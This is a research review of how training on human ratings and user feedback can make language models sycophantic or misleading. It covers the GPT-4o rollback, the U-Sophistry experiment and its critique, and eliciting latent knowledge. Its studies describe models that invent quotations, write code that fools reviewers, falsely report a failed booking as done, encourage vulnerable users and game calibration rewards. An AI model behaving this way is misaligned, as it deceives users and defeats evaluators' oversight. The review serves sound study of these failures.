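Sharma and colleagues' analysis of HH-RLHF didn't separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues made this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which covers HH-RLHF and two newer datasets. They used a judge model to decide whether each claim by a user was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. In two checks totaling 398 examples, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human verdicts about 92% of the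 time.

For each dataset, the researchers took the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more with the user than its rival did, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The differences are in percentage points:

| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
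| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public on an open website. Community Alignment has raters from five countries and aims to represent different values. In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree.

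Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the common explanation that raters teach models to flatter. The overall differences are small, and the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is an important exception, because its voters strongly preferred answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. These voters were real users comparing responses, which fits the conjecture that people who write a prompt are more likely to reward agreement with it, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test this.

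The study gives less information about technical questions, because none of the eight combinations of claim and subject it highlights covers false factual claims, such as a user's belief in the 95% figure. If raters prefer agreement with true claims, and most users' claims in a dataset are true, a reward model can predict many choices just by favouring agreement, and it may then favour agreement with false claims as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest auditing and reweighting the data by the validity of the claims.

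Some sycophancy also depends on what a model reads before it answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. Ratings may have made the models more responsive to such details, but the experiment doesn't test where that tendency came from.

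### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It had added users' clicks to its reward signals before the update. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described the updated model as praising virtually any idea, however impractical or harmful.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become too supportive and insincere. A few days later, it wrote in a longer account that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

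The longer account also explains why OpenAI's checks did not catch the problem. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

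The A/B test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it relied partly on the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in such a test too, and the flattery will look like an improvement. To detect it, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as a direct measure of sycophancy.

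The case is weaker evidence about technical mistakes, because OpenAI described flattering users, validating their doubts, and encouraging anger and impulsive actions, not factual errors. But a thumbs-up is also unreliable on factual questions. Someone who asks about a positive test result often can't tell whether the answer is right, so their thumbs-up mostly records whether it seemed right.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with mistakes that users eventually discover, such as a recipe that fails. It would help less with the disease test example, because a patient who gets a negative result on a follow-up test may never learn that 95% was the wrong figure.

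### When confidence is a good guide

Confident answers are often more accurate than hesitant ones, so a rater who can't check the facts may be right to prefer them. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 on four-option multiple-choice questions and prompted them to express how certain they were. The models were right 53% of the time when they used emphatic phrases and 32% of the time when they hedged.

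Suppose a rater compares an emphatic answer that has a 53% chance of being right with a hedged answer that has a 32% chance, and whether one is right is independent of whether the other is. The probability that only the emphatic answer is right is 0.53 × 0.68 = 0.36, and the probability that only the hedged answer is right is 0.47 × 0.32 = 0.15. When exactly one is right, a rater who always picks the emphatic answer is therefore correct about 71% of the time (0.36 / 0.51), which is better than the 56% estimated earlier for non-experts who searched the web on difficult science questions.

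Tone indicates correctness only while it depends on how likely the model is to be right. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a hidden instruction set the tone instead, and the assertive answers contained more errors than the cautious ones. Training can also break the link. Suppose half of a model's answers are emphatic and half are hedged. At the accuracy rates above, 42.5% of its answers are right. If training removes the hedges without improving the model's knowledge, every answer will sound confident and 42.5% will still be right, so users can no longer use tone to decide which answers to check.

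Zhou and colleagues found that a few confident mistakes by an AI made people worse at judging when to trust it, even after its wording became reliable again. Participants played 50 rounds of a game in which they decided whether to trust an AI's answer and then learned whether it was right. When confident answers were always right and hedged answers always wrong, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. This group made the right decision in only 86% of rounds after the wording became reliable again. A third group saw five hedged correct answers instead and recovered to 98%.

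Where a computer can check the answer, a developer can reward confidence only when it is justified. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analyse rewards that depend on both the answer and the confidence, c, that the model states, from 0 to 1. One such reward, which earlier researchers proposed, is:

reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − c)²

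reward for a wrong answer = −c²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 20% confidence, a right answer earns 0.36 and a wrong one loses only 0.04. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c²

The slope of this expression with respect to c is 2(p − c), so the average reward is highest when c = p, which means the model states its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², so it also gains by answering more accurately.

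Without the 1 in the formula for a right answer, the highest possible reward would be 0, and a model could earn that by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can arise on real question sets. The usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one avoids this problem but ignores stated confidence, so a model loses no reward by bluffing.

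If raters decide which answers count as right, p becomes the chance that they approve. Suppose they mark the 95% answer to the disease-test question as correct 60% of the time and the 2% answer 40% of the time. The model would receive an average reward of 0.6² = 0.36 for the 95% answer and 0.4² = 0.16 for the 2% answer. It would learn to answer 95% and state 60% confidence. That confidence would match how often raters approve the answer, but users would take it as the chance that the answer is true.

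## Whether training on ratings teaches models to mislead their evaluators

Raters who wrongly believe the answer to the disease-test problem is 95% can train a model to repeat it. Training might also make the error harder to catch, because the model could learn to defend 95% well enough to convince raters who would have rejected a clumsier argument. Wen and colleagues use the term "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry, for cases where a model gets better at convincing evaluators of wrong answers without its developers intending this. The term describes an effect on people and doesn't require that the model intend to deceive them.

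In many earlier experiments on misleading models, researchers produced the behaviour on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or training it to write insecure code whenever a certain trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested whether ordinary RLHF would produce it by accident, and concluded that it does. In an ICLR 2026 blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training code may explain much of the result.

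### The experiment and its results

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the right answer. The second task was the programming experiment described earlier, which used problems from the APPS benchmark.

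A version of Meta's Llama 2 answered the reading questions, and a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. Both had 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning them on examples, the researchers trained them with PPO, using three different rewards in separate runs:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages.
- For reading, a general reward model imitated votes from Chatbot Arena.
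- For programming, the reward was the hand-built rule based on two simple tests.

Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, a website for freelancers, judged the reading answers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Wen and colleagues paid raters more for correct verdicts. They had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, but dropped those who did badly in a trial, for instance by agreeing blindly with the model.

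The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They rated their confidence that each answer was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
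| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the two figures refer to the same questions.

The first and third rows also give an estimate of where the extra approval went. Approving a right answer raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate, while approving a wrong answer raises both. If the share of correct answers, c, stays the same, then:

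change in approval of right answers = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2c

change in approval of wrong answers = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2(1 − c)

Figures in the post by Chandna and colleagues put the reading model's accuracy at about half and the programming model's at about 35%. With those values, the changes in percentage points are:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
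|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | −10 | +22 |
| Reading, general reward | +2 | +17 |
| Programming | 0 | +22 |

By this estimate, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, right answers even became less convincing, and raters gave the wrong verdict more than half the time.

Wen and colleagues found that 71% of raters made more mistakes after the model was trained with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. The raters didn't put in less effort either. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

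### How the wrong answers changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, so raters weren't convinced. After training, it was more relevant. One question was about what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with made-up economic statistics presented as quotations. The rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

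The earlier model also contradicted itself. In one case it started out arguing for option A but ended up arguing for B, and the rater noticed. The trained model argued for its wrong choice throughout, so raters lost a useful sign of error.

Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before RLHF, they typically failed the first test a student wrote. After RLHF, some passed all three to five of a student's tests and still failed the benchmark. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and had a clear structure that made its mistake easy to find. The one written after RLHF passed only 26.8%, but it used hard-to-follow nested loops and passed every test the students tried.

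The trained model's wrong programs generally had more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make code easier to follow. They were also less likely to contain the mistakes students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the students' tests. But the training reward and the students both relied on simple tests, and a program that passes one set will often pass the other, so the model may not have needed to learn anything about its reviewers.

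As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. The programming model earned a reward only if its program passed every benchmark test, and the reading model only if it chose the right option. Both became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. Only the reading model's choice affected its reward, so its arguments remained weak, and raters often marked themselves as unsure. In programming, the students' confidence matched the programs' correctness better. So how convincing wrong answers become under reinforcement learning depends on what is rewarded.

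The researchers also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code, and a probe separated its good code from its bad code almost perfectly. On the RLHF-trained model, a similar probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a deliberately sabotaged model has to represent whether the trigger for writing flawed code is present, while a model that writes a wrong program by accident may have no internal sign that anything is wrong.

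### Stories too short to answer from

Chandna and colleagues originally planned to build on the experiment. They ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward and, as in the original, reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model picked one letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

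The code turned out to cut every story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not. With the full story, it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly, so it could at least do the task itself.

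A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would score about 56% on the training set (0.114 + 0.886 / 2), though clues in the wording of the options might have raised that slightly. The model started at about 52%, so it had almost no room to improve, and the finding that RLHF failed to make its answers more accurate is weak evidence about RLHF.

The two reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible, but couldn't check its quotations or claims against the text. An honest argument for the right option had no advantage over an equally fluent one for the wrong option.

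For their own version, Chandna and colleagues made three kinds of change:

1. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model.
2. They replaced Llama 2, which can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, with the newer and slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B.
3. They told the language model to reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

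### What the ablation separates

Because three things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation to find out which one mattered. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. The researchers kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that wasn't given the text.

| Run | Story | Model and instructions | Accuracy after RLHF | Did accuracy fall as the reward rose? |
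|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened | Original | About 50% | Yes, slightly |
| Ablation | Shortened | New | Little better than guessing | No |
| All changes | Full | New | 72% | No |

The last two runs differ only in access to the story, so that access explains the gain in accuracy. But the fall in accuracy had already disappeared in the ablation, where the stories were still cut, so the new model or the new instructions must have removed it. This conflicts with Chandna and colleagues' statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. They didn't test the new model and the new instructions separately, and argue that either explanation would make the original finding fragile.

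The rewritten instructions may have mattered more than they seem to. They describe an automatic check that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and tell the reward model to distrust unverified ones. Inventing quotations was one of the original model's main ways of convincing people, and the check makes it much less rewarding even when the reward model can't read the story.

Chandna and colleagues count a model as reward hacking only when its training reward rises and its accuracy falls. Unintended sophistry can occur without a fall in accuracy. If a model's accuracy stays near 50% while its arguments become more persuasive, people will approve more wrong answers, which is what Wen and colleagues measured. The ablation therefore doesn't rule out sophistry, and testing for it would have required human raters.

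Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward or on the programming task, though they inspected the code for both. Each corrected run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they had a limited academic budget. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often, or how strongly, standard RLHF has that effect.

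### The reply from Wen and colleagues

In a reply included in the version of the post on the forum LessWrong, the original researchers say they built the flaws into the rewards on purpose, to simulate imperfect supervision. They did not tell the models to deceive people, fine-tune them on deceptive examples or reward deception directly, so they still regard the sophistry as unintended. They call intention "a spectrum" and accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

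They defend the shortened stories on the grounds that popular reinforcement learning software often cuts long inputs. Leading developers may have enough computing power to avoid this, but many other companies may not. They also argue that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates realistic supervision, because people with little time can't check a long article for every answer.

The argument about limited time is a reasonable one for withholding the passage from the reward model, but the raters in the human study did have the passage, though for only three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Raters' limited time also doesn't justify withholding the passage from the language model. People who ask a model about a document usually supply it.

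Even if cutting inputs is common, that doesn't help the original claim much. The paper presented its training as standard and innocuous, and according to Chandna and colleagues it mentioned neither the shortened stories nor the reward model's missing text, so readers couldn't have known that the model was mostly guessing. What the experiment can show doesn't depend on whether the researchers chose these conditions or overlooked them.

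It does show, more narrowly, that when a model can't find out the answer and its reward can't detect a bluff, training makes the bluff more convincing. This does happen on hard technical questions, where the model may not know the answer and the raters may not know enough to check it. In the reading experiment, though, the code created this situation for nearly nine in ten questions.

### What remains of the three results

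The reading result with the general reward is the weakest of the three. Raters approved 70.2% of the trained model's wrong answers on the questions compared, but when the model could read the story, training made it much more accurate.

People might still find the 72% model's remaining mistakes more convincing than before. Suppose the false positive rate rose as it did in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Each mistake would be harder to spot, but wrong answers that were approved would still fall from 24% of all answers (0.51 × 0.467) to 20% (0.28 × 0.702), because there would be fewer wrong answers. Showing raters the corrected model's answers would settle whether this happens.

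Training with the task-specific reward had the same faults, and neither Chandna and colleagues nor their critics cite a published corrected run. Full access to the story would probably help here too. One fault is arguably worse here, because the reward model learned from people who had aids it lacked. In the earlier study that supplied their verdicts, a tool confirmed whether quotations were genuine, and some judges heard both sides of a debate. Without those aids, a reward model can learn which arguments tended to win but not why they deserved to win.

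The control partly defends both reading results. If the control model, which was trained on true correctness, used the same shortened stories, it also lacked most of the facts, yet it misled people much less. In that case, missing text alone would not be enough to produce the effect, and the reward for plausible arguments must have contributed, although this doesn't make the training realistic.

The programming result holds up best. Its reward did depend on whether the code worked, at least on simple cases. The training code truncated roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They did not test this with a corrected run.

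The programming study has other limits. It had only ten students, and the test of whether their error rates rose gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Wen and colleagues also didn't test how the result would change with more skilled raters. Most importantly, the reward was a fixed rule that copied how these students checked code, not a reward model trained on preference comparisons. The result is good evidence that a model trained to pass a weak check will produce errors that people using a similar check miss, but weaker evidence about a typical RLHF reward model, which combines many raters' opinions of many kinds of answer.

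### Training on users' thumbs-up clicks

Developers can train on feedback from users as well as from paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users. Carroll is also one of the three critics of the reading experiment, so his doubts about it don't come from a general belief that feedback training is safe.

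The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the most positive and most negative examples.

One of the four settings involved a factual claim that users couldn't check. A user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error. Over several rounds, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

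The other settings concerned advice and opinions more than facts. In one, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for agreeing. The chatbot learned to encourage them.

Not all users would reward such replies, so the researchers also ran versions in which few did. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. That information originally hinted that these users were gullible, but the result held when the researchers removed the hint.

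Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. If a model misleads all of the vulnerable 2% and nobody else, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain two misleading ones on average, and about 13% of such samples will contain none (0.98¹⁰⁰). This model scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it did before training.

Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training barely reduced harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using a judge model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking setting, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying but taught it to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge model was less likely to catch.

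These results depend on simulated users whom Williams and colleagues instructed to reward certain harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows how training responds to such users, not how common they are in real life. The researchers argue that even a small minority would matter. They cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence from real people, but the later doubts about the reading task weaken that support.

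### Claims that shoppers cannot check

Liang, Hu and colleagues (*Machine Bullshit*, 2025) tested whether training for immediate satisfaction weakens the link between a model's knowledge and its claims. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, unlike lying, which involves paying attention to the truth in order to hide it.

In their main test, a model advises a shopper who wants a certain feature, such as 8K resolution. The shopper can see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the model knew about the cheapest product: that it had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. A judge model then classified what the assistant had told the shopper. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

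| What the model knew about the product | Claimed it had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, the chance that the model's information supports a positive claim falls from 73% before training (87.5 / 120.2) to 39% afterwards (97.8 / 250.2). A shopper therefore learns much less from the trained model's positive claims, although its replies got higher ratings, with more than 80% receiving the top score of 5.

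The model may simply have become confused about the products. To test this, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to an answer as its internal belief. They then calculated:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between internal belief and explicit claim|

The index is 0 if the model's claims match its beliefs exactly or, like a consistent liar's, reverse them exactly, and 1 if claims and beliefs are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly still had the information but had become less committed to reporting it. They measured belief by the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice question, which is only a rough measure. But in two of the three situations the relevant fact was in the model's prompt, so ignorance can't explain most of the false claims.

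Training also made paltering more harmful. Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, so a rater who checked each sentence for truth would miss it. The researchers measured how much each type of misleading language reduced the value shoppers got from their choices. After training, the loss linked to paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, which made it the most harmful type.

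Misleading language increased by only about 4–10% on two broader sets of prompts, which covered advice from various AI assistants and political questions. Those results are also less certain, because a judge model did the labelling, and people whom the researchers asked to label the same kinds of language agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

The trained models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. It also tested a remedy in which evaluators saw a simulated outcome of the advice before they rated it, so a shopper could find out that the product lacked the feature. Models trained on this later feedback served users better than models trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. The method works only for mistakes that the simulated outcome reveals.

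### Why users are easier to exploit than paid raters

Shoppers in that experiment approved false claims because they lacked information, as anyone in their position could have. The therapy chatbot, however, exploited particular people. Williams and colleagues argue that this kind of exploitation arises mainly from training on user feedback. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, such as using a confident tone or writing code that passes simple tests. But a user's messages and history can reveal what will please that user.

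The division isn't perfect, because some paid raters write their own prompts and talk to the model before rating it, and so reveal something about themselves. Anthropic's raters did this for a dataset in 2022. The Chatbot Arena votes used to train the general reward model in the reading experiment did come from users, but that model learned a single standard from all of them and couldn't tailor its scores to a particular voter.

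Chandna and colleagues rely on the same distinction. They accept that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in released products, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but they doubt that the reading experiment shows that paid raters' feedback has the same effect. Williams and colleagues expect the difference to be one of degree, since a model can exploit any imperfect source of reward.

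In the disease test, a model trained on paid raters' choices could learn a persuasive defence of the 95% figure only if that defence convinced many raters, and it would then give the same defence to everyone. A model trained on users' clicks could learn to answer 2% when the user is a statistician and 95% when the user is a patient who has already mentioned that figure. Both users would click thumbs-up, and a developer who tested the model with neutral questions might see only the right answer.

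## Whether a model can learn the truth from mistaken ratings

A model that answers 2% to a statistician and 95% to a worried patient can work out the right figure. The developer wants it to give everyone that figure, but can train it only on raters' judgments, some of which are wrong. Whether this training can succeed depends on how predictable the raters' mistakes are and how closely the model fits them.

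### Why training may favour the raters' answer

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show under different plans, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake. The system has to take the fake into account to predict the footage correctly, but people who see only the footage can't tell that the diamond is gone. The developer therefore trains an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using people's own answers as training data.

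The reporter could learn to translate what the system has worked out into human terms and answer that the diamond is gone. It could instead learn to predict what a person watching the footage would believe, and answer that the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues call the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator. For models trained on ratings, plainer names are truth-reporter and rater-predictor. On the disease test question, a truth-reporter answers 2%, while a rater-predictor answers 95% if its raters believe that figure.

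The argument that training produces a rater-predictor has four premises:

1. Training rewards answers that raters approve, whether or not they are true.
2. Raters approve wrong answers to some questions.
3. Their mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn.
4. Training continues until the model has learned that pattern, even though reporting the truth would earn almost as much reward.

The disease test satisfies the first three if most raters believe the 95% figure. Suppose raters give the wrong verdict on 3% of all questions. The table shows how often each kind of model would match their verdicts on new questions:

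| | Raters' mistakes are random | Raters' mistakes follow a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-reporter | 97% | 97% |
| Perfect rater-predictor | 97% | 100% |

No model can predict random mistakes, so the model that reports the truth does as well as any model could. When the mistakes follow a pattern, it loses 3 percentage points.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because training can use only those 3 points. Christiano and colleagues write that the learning process would favour the human simulator if people ever make a mistake, but that is true of the best possible fit to the data, and real training may stop before reaching it. In an appendix, they accept that a method that favoured honest answers with perfect labels would still do so with some small amount of error. If it needed only 10,000 examples to learn honest reporting, it could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in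 10,000. Researchers have measured error rates thousands of times higher on technical questions.

Even if all four premises hold, a model could earn the missing 3 points without becoming a full rater-predictor. It could report the truth everywhere except where raters err, for instance by learning one false rule about screening tests. That model would be wrong only about screening tests, whereas a full rater-predictor would also repeat people's mistakes on subjects that no rater had judged. Both would earn the same reward on the rated questions, so the developer can't tell from the ratings which one it has trained.

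Removing every mistake from the data wouldn't guarantee that the model learns to report the truth either, because the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to questions that people always judge correctly. Christiano and colleagues worry that the simulator may be easier to learn, since it only has to reproduce human reasoning, while the translator has to map the system's possibly much larger model of the world onto human concepts. They consider this a more fundamental obstacle than mistaken labels. One proposed fix was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a human simulator could also earn that reward by picking at random among the situations that a person would consider possible.

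For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training several reporters in different ways and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. They also suggest finding the few examples that most push a reporter towards imitating people, and relabelling them more carefully. Relabelling could correct a rare slip, but not a mistaken belief that the people checking the labels share.

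### Whether a strong model can outgrow a weak teacher

The optimistic reply is that the fourth premise is false. A model that has read a great deal of medicine and statistics may need ratings only to learn what the task is. If most of the ratings reward correct answers, it may learn to answer correctly and ignore the mistaken ratings. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of human raters.

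They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure of success was:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. The results of plain training on the weak labels differed greatly between tasks:

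| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Preference comparisons used for ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, which they couldn't have done by copying them perfectly. But the result was weakest on the task closest to RLHF, the ChatGPT comparisons. That task tested whether a large model could recover human raters' preferences from a small model's imitation of them. Because the "correct" labels were the raters' own choices, it didn't test whether a model can learn the truth despite raters' mistakes. If the raters had picked the 95% answer, a student that picked 2% would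 have counted as wrong.

Burns and colleagues improved the results on language questions by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. On the disease test, this method would help a model that was already inclined to answer 2%, but it would reinforce the raters' mistake in a model that shared it.

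### Mistakes that are easy to copy

The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if the student repeated some of the errors. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on the ChatGPT comparisons often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. This supports the fourth premise, since more training brought the student closer to its supervisor's errors. But larger students repeated fewer of these errors than smaller ones.

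Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of mistake while keeping the number the same. They used a set of science questions and simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal features. In one test, the supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it improved little on the supervisor. In another, the researchers reversed correct labels at random, and the student became much more accurate than the labels it had learned from.

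In the most informative test, the researchers added random errors to the flawed supervisor's labels. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the supervisor's systematic mistakes, so it was only about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors were added.

In a more extreme test on language questions, the researchers added a sentence to each prompt stating the supervisor's verdict and asking what the model thought. The model could then imitate the supervisor by simply copying the verdict. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence method. A user who writes "I'm 95% likely to be ill, right?" and then rates the reply creates much the same situation, because the prompt shows which answer the user will approve.

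Human raters' mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's. Burns and colleagues point out that language models become good at predicting what people will say by learning from human writing, whereas the student models in their experiments were not trained to predict weak models. But human writing also contains correct answers, which may have made the truth unusually easy to recover in those experiments. Both points apply to the disease test, since textbooks explain the 2% answer and also describe the common mistake.

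Later work clarified when the optimistic result should hold. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's errors and traces them mainly to the quality of the teacher and to overfitting the teacher's labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A student that copies its teacher perfectly never disagrees with it, so the guaranteed improvement is zero.

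Egashira and colleagues' 2026 experiments with faulty checkers tested systematic mistakes more directly. When a checker accepted near misses, the models stopped improving early, which is evidence for the fourth premise under reinforcement learning. But those models got most answers wrong at the start, so the experiments don't show what would happen to a model that already gave the right answer nearly every time.

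### One choice, several explanations

A developer might instead try to correct the ratings by working out what the raters really wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why choices alone can't reveal this. They describe a person by a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into choices, including any biases and false beliefs. Very different pairs can produce the same choice on the disease test:

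| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Believes 95% is correct | 95% |
| The more alarming answer | Knows that 2% is correct, but picks the higher figure | 95% |
| The wrong answer | Believes 95% is correct, and always picks whatever serves the goal worst | 95% |

If the first explanation is right, the model should answer 2%, because the rater would want that answer after learning the facts. If the second is right, the rater already has what they wanted.

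More ratings can rule out particular explanations. For example, a rater who likes alarming answers should also choose them on other questions. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any pattern of choices and any goal, some planner leads from that goal to those choices. Their proof uses a planner that makes the observed choices regardless of the goal.

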